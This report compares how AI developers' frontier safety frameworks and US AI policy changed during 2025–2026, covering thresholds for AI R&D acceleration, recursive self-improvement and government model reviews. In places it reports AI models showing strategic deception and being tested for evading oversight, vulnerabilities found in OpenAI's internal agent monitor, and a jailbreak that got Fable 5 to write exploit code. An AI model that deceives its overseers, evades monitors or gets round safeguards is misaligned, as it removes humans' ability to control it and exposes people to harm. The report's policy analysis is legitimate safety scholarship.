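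METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely their scores track wider abilities.

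METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it said the material could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would also help a rival. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the division. That check would have helped show whether safety work was speeding up along with everything else.

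In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) drew the much stronger conclusion that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, could be near. He argued that since METR had seen no clear bottleneck, a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Deciding which very large training run to pay for could become a bottleneck once the work around it is fast, because it is harder to automate than coding and small experiments.

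### Three versions of a warning

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its next statements on the threshold appeared in its prospectus. It warned in the original filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the 2 November amendment, it admitted that this had already happened at least once. It also said it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

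A week later, on 9 November, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", or that it was close to replacing the company's research staff. METR (2026) had tested the model in September and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, partly because it did well on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

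The next day, in a second amendment, Anthropic determined that the threshold had been met, citing "what we expect from future models" and how fast its work was advancing overall. It also removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The system card and the prospectus are consistent, because the card covered one model while the amendment covered the direction of the company's research. Anthropic also had a good reason to act on a forecast, since a company that waited for proof would always act late. As it said in the filing, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished.

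Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected them to make research, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from describing some material, including forecasts of future models' scores.

### What the determination required

The determination called for measures Anthropic had already planned in version 3.0, such as security research and an AI-assisted search of its development records, which it calls "eyes on everything". The planned alignment tests include examining models' internal workings. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of the determination.

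The duty to delay in Anthropic's policy probably did not apply, even though a forecast can trigger it. It requires either that Anthropic be clearly ahead or that all its close competitors have strong safety arguments. Neither seems likely, since OpenAI is close behind and several other developers are competing.

The same finding would have had heavier consequences under version 2.2, which required at least ASL-4 security at AI R&D-5. Anthropic now only recommends that kind of protection to the industry. So the February rewrite changed little for the models of the time but made a large difference nine months later.

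The policy change may also have made Anthropic more willing to admit that it had met the threshold. Williams and Freund had argued that the old policy discouraged such admissions by making them so burdensome. In November, Anthropic declared a threshold met before any model had clearly crossed it, as their argument would lead one to expect once the burden was reduced. Securities law gave Anthropic another motive, because a company selling shares can be liable for leaving out an important risk.

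IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that in the 2 November amendment, Anthropic said it did not intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight and a sufficient understanding of the process, even if that became technically possible. The company was therefore considering revising the policy to keep people in charge of frontier development.

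Such a rule would tighten the policy if Anthropic made it binding, but how much would depend largely on what counts as oversight. It could mean that people approve each important research decision, or only that they can stop the system when something looks wrong. Even approval may not be enough, because a manager who signs off on an experiment without being able to follow the reasoning behind it provides very little protection. Anthropic warned in its own filing that it "may lose visibility" into some of its processes, which any group of people might then find difficult to understand and control.

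### The statement of 18 November

Eight days after the determination, and a day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They said Anthropic had used safety as a brand while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that it was not a safe AI company.

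The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and wants much slower development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze also signed. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the organiser's own newsletter, reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Anthropic nevertheless raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering.

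In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the statement, the organisers object to the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct. Their charges include presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropping the promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes a more detailed case, citing the prospectus as showing that Claude writes over 90 percent of its own code and accusing Anthropic of removing key tripwires for self-improvement from its policy.

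The charge that Anthropic quietly removed its tripwires is partly right. Anthropic removed the threshold for entry-level research and weakened the requirements at the higher one. But it kept the higher threshold, and announced in November that it had met it. "Quietly" is a poor description of the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained at length. It better describes the November determination, which appeared in a single paragraph of an amended prospectus.

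Anthropic defended continuing with the same argument it had made in February, that a careful developer who stops alone gives the lead to careless ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that self-improvement could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI, and should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and to push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

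Both sides favoured a general slowdown but disagreed about who should move first. Anthropic's argument is strongest if its rivals are about as advanced as it is, because stopping would then gain little time, and weaker if Anthropic is setting the pace. METR's evidence doesn't settle this, since METR had comparable access to only one company's acceleration. Because the signatories include people who want AI built faster, their statement doesn't establish which policy Anthropic should adopt instead.

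### OpenAI's higher threshold and heavier response

OpenAI had defined two levels for the same danger in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, under the heading AI Self-improvement. Their triggers and responses differ from those of Anthropic's threshold.

| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Help as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Act as a superhuman research scientist |
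| Pace of progress | Twice the pace without AI, with automation supplying a substantial part | No measure | A generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Response | Monitoring, security research, alignment tests and reports | Security that meets OpenAI's High standard | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |

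For Anthropic and for OpenAI's Critical level, either of the first two rows is enough.

The square-root model gives a rough estimate of how much labour each threshold requires. If an assistant does as much work as the researcher it helps, OpenAI's High level corresponds to twice the labour and about 1.4 times the progress. Anthropic's threshold requires four times the labour, and the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level requires 25 times. On METR's figures, a company accelerating as much as Anthropic would be past High but well short of Critical.

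Anthropic set a lower threshold with a mild response, and OpenAI set a very high one with a severe response. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier warning, but crossing it changes less of what the company does. OpenAI's threshold would matter more if the company applied it literally, but its conduct with Astra in August suggests it might instead stop only the work that did not meet its new controls.

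One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is a faster pace of AI progress, which it can also confirm only after the speedup has begun. At five times the 2024 pace, three months spent confirming the speedup would bring as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI partly deals with this delay by setting a second test, a superhuman research agent, which it could detect before the pace changed, and by requiring extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical.

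Mowshowitz considered METR's findings at Anthropic consistent with OpenAI's own statements about acceleration. OpenAI has also had problems supervising AI agents that do research. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, spent three weeks inside the company examining the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the July version of the system, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the working system, but METR had not verified the repairs.

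## Did Google DeepMind and other developers tighten or loosen their frameworks?

Google DeepMind both tightened and loosened its framework. Between May 2024 and April 2026 it published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and the later ones cover more risks, including one that OpenAI had dropped. Over the same period, Google deleted its statement that it might pause development, removed the numbers from its thresholds and gave more weight to what other companies do. The record of changes at Meta, Microsoft and xAI is much sparser.

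### Critical Capability Levels

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities the model would need. It also sets an earlier alert threshold to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google analyses it more closely and draws up a response plan. Since version 2.0 of the framework, a model that reaches a critical level for misuse has also needed a safety case before general release.

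The table compares the main thresholds in versions 1.0 (2024), 2.0 (2025), 3.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Helping non-experts with known biological threats, or experts with new ones | Greatly increasing a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" from low- to medium-resourced actors | As 3.0, plus a lower tracked level |
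| Cyberattack | Automating attacks on weakly defended organisations, or enabling amateurs to carry out severe attacks | Drastically cutting the cost of attacks on weakly defended organisations, or cutting the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" from high-impact attacks | As 3.0 |
| Manipulation | None | None | One exploratory level | As 3.0 |
| Faster AI research | For example, algorithmic progress three times as fast | For example, AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | As 3.0 |
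| Misalignment | Possible future addition | Two levels | Two levels, "illustrative only" | One tracked level |
| Security for misuse levels | Not assigned | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level 2+ |
| If safeguards are not ready | Google "would" pause or add other protocols | The response plan "may" include a pause | No mention of a pause | No mention of a pause |

Google tightened the framework in version 2.0 by adding chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to the risks it covers. It also loosened the framework by removing the separate capability level for helping experts create new biological threats and the level for autonomy, which covered a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. Anthropic had downgraded its own replication threshold to a checkpoint in October 2024, and OpenAI stopped tracking self-replication in April 2025. Within six months,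 all three companies had stopped treating it as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind (2025) said version 2.0 resulted from work with outside experts and from its experience applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0.

### From capability to expected harm

Google made its most important change to the thresholds in version 3.0. Before, it had mostly asked what a model enabled someone to do. It now asks how much more harm would probably follow than in a world without generative AI.

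Suppose a model triples a small group's chance of carrying out a successful attack, from 1 to 3 percent. Under version 2.0 of Google's framework, that might count as a substantial increase in the group's ability. Under version 3.0, the assessment also depends on how many such groups exist and how much damage they would do. If there were one such group, it made one attempt every ten years, and a successful attack killed 1,000 people, the model would add two expected deaths a year. Google does not give a figure for how much expected harm counts as severe.

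Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that Google DeepMind had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. There is a good case for this, since good answers to biology questions don't prove real-world danger and safeguards can hinder legitimate scientists. But outsiders can repeat a capability test much more easily than an estimate of harm, and Google describes its estimates as "highly uncertain".

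The threshold for faster AI research also became harder to check in version 3.0, when Google removed the numerical figure and left only the word "substantially". The first version's figure was threefold and the second's was twofold, but these may have meant much the same thing, because the threefold figure applied only to algorithms. If better algorithms supply half of AI progress and more computing power supplies the rest, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the overall pace (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2).

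Version 3.0 also dropped the words "can or" from version 2.0's description of a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development. On a literal reading, a model can no longer reach this level until it has already sped up progress, however capable it is. This change loosened the framework, while Anthropic did the opposite in 2026 by allowing an expected acceleration to count.

### The warnings came before the redefinition

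Two of Google's models had reached alert thresholds before the company rewrote its thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack in the first half of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version designed for longer reasoning, then reached the alert thresholds for cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, seven weeks before version 3.0 of the framework.

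According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro that November under the new definitions, the model did not even reach the warning line.

Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been at least as good at biology as earlier Gemini models. It did significantly better than they did on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work, with a notable gain over Deep Think on cloning problems, and showed no significant change on a virology troubleshooting test. Google attributed the different result to a framework that was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The change in definition therefore probably explains more of the result than any change in the models.

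Two points count in Google's favour, although this looks like moving a line after a model has crossed it. First, the company had more evidence about practical harm than a question-and-answer test provides. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time in gathering public information. Google also considered preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices doing laboratory work with AI help to novices with only the internet. Second, Google kept its biological safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so there is no sign that protection weakened even though the written duty did.

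In cybersecurity, the new definition made less difference. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the alert threshold, having solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models solved six. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts, which is suitably cautious, since a real attacker can also try repeatedly. Google had expected its tests to become too easy, so it had built 13 harder ones that simulated complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, so Google concluded that the model was below the critical level.

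That conclusion is reasonable for late 2025, but it depended on the harder tests being ready in time. A company that has to invent a new test after a model passes the old one has a strong incentive to make the new test difficult.

### What happened to the pause

Google's promise to pause was never as firm as Anthropic's. Version 1.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework allowed alternatives to a pause. In version 2.0, a pause became one possible part of a response plan, and by version 3.0 Google no longer mentioned it. Flynn and colleagues did not discuss the deletion when they announced version 3.0.

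Google can still refuse to release a model, because someone inside the company must first approve the safety case. But from version 3.0 of its framework, Google required its deployment safeguards for misuse "only for external deployment, not further development". It still applies a security test to development, though that test gives the company considerable discretion.

Google also dropped the fixed testing intervals of version 1.0. Version 2.0 called only for regular tests, and version 3.0 tied them to a new model's first external release and to later versions of the model with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Under version 3.1, an improved model needs another full assessment only if Google believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. This saves work on minor updates, but Google must judge how much an improvement matters before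 doing the full assessment.

Since version 2.0 of its framework, Google has said it may test more often or move its warning lines if the pace of progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. This is a sensible provision and the framework's most direct response to faster progress, but the word "may" leaves Google free to take neither step.

### Security that depends on other companies

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described five levels of security but didn't say which level each dangerous capability required. In version 2.0, Google adopted RAND's security levels and matched them to its capability thresholds. Google recommended level 2 for misuse, level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and level 4 for a model that can automate AI research. These changes made the framework stricter and clearer, although Google called the levels recommendations for the whole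 field.

It also said that they would work only if the whole field adopted them and would otherwise be "of limited social utility". The argument is strongest for the theft of model weights. If three companies have equally dangerous models and one protects its weights badly, a thief will target that company, and the other two companies' spending on security will prevent little harm. Google said in 2025 that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Anthropic took a similar position a year later, when it turned its own level 4 requirement into an industry recommendation.

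Google then made it easier to lower the recommended level. In version 2.0, Google might lower it if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In version 3.0, it was enough that comparable public models had weaker security. Google could also treat its security as adequate if it matched what other developers applied to similar models. The company can therefore lower its security to match other developers, even if they are careless.

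Google applies similar reasoning to releases. If another public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google considers the additional risk from its own release likely to be low. OpenAI has a comparable marginal-risk clause, but it must announce when it uses the clause and stay more protective than its rival. Google has not committed to either condition.

Google tightened its framework in version 3.1 by raising the standard for all its misuse thresholds to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. Google can meet the standard with measures such as a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, simulated attacks by skilled adversaries and a response team available around the clock, but it may use other measures instead. By contrast, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard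 eleven months earlier.

In version 3.1, Google also removed the words "for example" before its list of conditions for accepting the risk from a dangerous model. This made requirements of conditions that could be read as illustrations in version 3.0, though the exceptions for matching other companies remain.

### Google adds manipulation after OpenAI drops it

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework on 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* noted the contrast with OpenAI and reported that Google had developed new tests, including studies with human participants.

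One of those tests, on Gemini 3 Pro, involved 610 people recruited online. Some talked with a chatbot that Google had given manipulative techniques and told to argue for a position. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how much people's opinions changed and whether they would donate money or sign a petition. The chatbot had more influence than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither came near the warning line.

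In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when its only task was to help a user reach a decision. Google didn't count this towards the threshold, because it defined the danger as misuse by people and judged the model mainly by how effective its manipulation was.

The study weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release. But it doesn't show that Google can measure the danger it describes, since a conversation with a paid participant is very different from months of contact with a voter or an official. Google calls both the threshold and its assessment exploratory.

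OpenAI and Google disagreed less about the danger of persuasion than their decisions suggest. OpenAI thought that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. Google also pointed to "social defenses", and to the slower pace of the harm, but only to argue against very expensive security. It still requires a safety case before it releases a model that reaches the threshold, so its framework is now clearly stricter than OpenAI's on persuasion.

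### Misalignment and AI research

In version 2.0, Google introduced two levels for what it called deceptive alignment, meaning that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model would reach the first level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could no longer rule out a serious loss of control. As a safeguard, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model would reach the second level when such monitoring no longer worked. Google was still researching a safeguard for that level.

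Version 3.0 weakened this part of the framework. Google had called automated monitoring "an effective mitigation", but now called it "one possible mitigation" and described the whole section as illustrative. It also said it would not use either level to decide whether a model's risk was acceptable.

At the same time, Google DeepMind strengthened the rules for models that reach its AI research thresholds. Those models would now need a safety case before large-scale use inside Google as well as before release. Flynn and colleagues sensibly reasoned that a company would probably build such models into its own AI development, where a misaligned one could do serious damage without reaching a customer.

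Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro show why testing a model's abilities matters here. The model solved 3 of 11 challenges about understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 about acting without detection. Outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not yet good enough at hiding what it did. That argument is fair for a weak model but will fail once models get better at hiding their actions.

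Google merged misalignment and AI research in version 3.1 of its framework. It made the first of its two misalignment levels binding by turning it into a new threshold for stealth and situational awareness, with periodic risk assessments and a test for accepting the risk. Google removed the second level, and its change log describes the merger but doesn't mention the removal. The framework therefore no longer has a threshold for models that can evade monitoring of their reasoning. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that such a threshold would be useful.

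Google also changed which internal uses its framework covers. Version 3.0 applied to large-scale internal deployment, and version 3.1 applies to high-risk uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research. Risk is probably a better test than scale, since a small-scale use can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

### Assessing lesser harms

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, one for stealth and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are lower thresholds for "significant but not severe" harm. A model that reaches one needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a full safety case.

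A model might help a small group carry out a chemical attack that could kill dozens of people but not thousands. Under version 3.0, if Google judged this to be below severe harm, it could accept the model for release without further safeguards under the framework. Under version 3.1, the model could reach the tracked level, and Google would then have to review the safeguards and approve the remaining risk before release. This difference might have mattered for Deep Think, because once Google had decided that the model was below the critical level for weapons, there was no lower threshold to check it against.

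*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at GovAI, welcomed the new levels and stronger security. The researcher also pointed out that Google does not explain how it separates significant harm from severe harm, the only difference between the two weapons thresholds. If Google judges a borderline model's potential harm to be significant rather than severe, the model does not need a safety case. The researcher found the stealth threshold vague and the new governance section thin. Version 2.0 named the councils that would approve response plans, but the later versions refer only to an appropriate governance function or body.

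Google gave little explanation for version 3.1. It added a short note to its September 2025 announcement, saying that the tracked levels would help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

This revision came before Google's next major generation of models, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model against both critical and tracked levels. Google found that some components of AI research were becoming automated, but that people remained involved and there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration". A month later, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold. The two findings are compatible, because the companies may be progressing at different speeds and Anthropic's finding relied partly on models it had not yet built.

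### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Few documented revisions exist for the other large developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. It gives version numbers only for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose listed versions were all current between late September 2025 and February 2026. It records no revision by Meta, xAI or Microsoft up to that point.

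A company can reinterpret vague rules without rewriting them, so a commitment with no recorded changes isn't necessarily stable. Meta's framework influenced the revisions mainly as a source for OpenAI's 2025 criteria.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) describes safeguards that make the model refuse requests likely to lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. This is xAI's own account of one model, and it does not show whether the company's general commitments had become stricter or looser.

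In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

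The code is closer to OpenAI's Model Spec than to a safety framework, because it describes how models should behave rather than what the company must do when models become dangerous. It would add to Microsoft's commitments without revising its Frontier Governance Framework. The code's rules have no capability threshold, so Microsoft would not need to forecast when to apply them. Microsoft would still need to show that its models follow the rules, which becomes harder as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

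## How have governments changed course after capability surprises?

Donald Trump kept a campaign promise by repealing the US government's main rule on advanced AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Seventeen months later, after months of alarm about what Anthropic's Mythos models could do to computer security, his administration forced the company to withdraw two models three days after their release. Governments also change their plans because of elections, lobbying and trade disputes, so a change that comes soon after a capability surprise may have another cause. The surprise is a better explanation if leaders acted against their own earlier position and aimed the new measure at the new capability.

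### The American reporting rule and its repeal

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training a very large model, how they protected its weights, and how it performed in safety tests. Until then, the White House had relied on voluntary promises from leading companies. The order came eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, which had made language models a political priority.

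The order described the models of concern as ones that might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. Tests for these abilities were crude, so Biden used computing power as an interim trigger. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences.

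Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Investors reacted a week later, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but its release can't have caused the repeal, because he had promised it during the campaign.

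R1 did show how much the old rule could miss. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about a thirtieth of Biden's threshold, and teaching the model to reason added comparatively little compute. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that a compute threshold can screen models but does not define risk. Regulators can measure compute before training begins, but better algorithms lower the amount a dangerous model needs, and developers can add abilities after the main training run with little extra compute.

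The US government reacted to R1 by first restricting exports of American AI technology and then promoting them. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it agreed to grant them. Trump's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July, called for less regulation and faster construction of data centres. It also encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that other countries would not build on Chinese ones. On the same day, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Executive Order 14320) set up a national effort to get American AI adopted abroad.

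Trump's AI Action Plan mostly loosened AI policy, though it also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks. DeepSeek probably explains the plan's support for open models, but not its overall direction, since Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, four days before the stock market reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model.

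### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026. The model could find and exploit serious software flaws, so the company gave it to roughly 50 organisations instead of the public. Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy two months earlier, so the government was worrying about a risk that the policy no longer covered.

Concern spread through the banking industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, and the White House drafted an order under which companies could show it their models before release. The James Madison Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already let the government test unreleased models informally since 2024, and it warns that a formal checkpoint would become a political tool.

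Trump called off the signing of an AI testing order on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he feared the order would end America's lead over China. He signed a version of it twelve days later. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* found the text almost identical to a leaked draft, except that the review period was 30 days instead of 90. The commentator, who opposed the order, was surprised that the concession was so small.

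Politics must explain the delay and the shorter review, because Mythos had not become less capable in those twelve days. But Trump signed the order even after saying publicly what he disliked about it, which is good evidence that the new models had changed the administration's mind. Mondaq's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reaches the same conclusion.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, focuses closely on hacking. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose which trusted partners will get it early. Much of the rest concerns defence. For example, agencies had 30 days to prioritise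 protecting their own systems, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

The 30-day review period comes before release to other trusted partners, which normally happens before public release. News reports such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) incorrectly placed the review in the month before public release.

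Trump's order only partly resembles the Biden rule he had revoked, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the resemblance as close. Biden required information from every developer above his threshold, whereas Trump asked for the model itself but let companies refuse. The NSA's benchmark is also better targeted than a count of operations because it measures the ability that causes the concern. However, outsiders can't see where the NSA sets the line or tell when the agency moves it.

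### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the company received a directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

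The government did not publish the directive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

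If Anthropic's account is right, officials were reacting to what Mythos could do rather than to a new capability surprise in the Amazon report. They treated a minor jailbreak as a sign that the safeguards around those abilities might fail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it uses a fair process set out in law.

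Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that an activity needs an export licence because it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often uses this power to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used it as broadly as in the directive. In May 2025, the department had announced that it would rescind Biden's main AI export rule, which it called a burden on innovation.

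Export law is also why the directive was so poorly suited to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, but the order applied only to foreigners. It blocked Americans too only because Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups.

Anthropic and the government were already in a political dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had also resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the administration was concerned about safety or wanted to hurt a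 company it disliked.

The government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards as well as the model, and tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks.

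Those promises tightened Anthropic's commitments more directly than most of its own revisions that year. Anthropic made them just after the government had switched off the company's most valuable products, and while it was preparing to sell shares.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, so its case helps separate the two explanations. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that capable.

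OpenAI complied on 26 June, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations had access. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the strongest version was below the Critical cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Its own rules would therefore have allowed it to release the model with its existing safeguards. OpenAI agreed to the request as a short-term step and said such a process should not become the default.

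OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after testing by CAISI and what Sam Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. Fortune's headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), suggests that the talks led to some changes in the product. Hostility to Anthropic can't explain this case, but it may explain why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request. The difference may also be because Anthropic's model was already public and OpenAI's was not.

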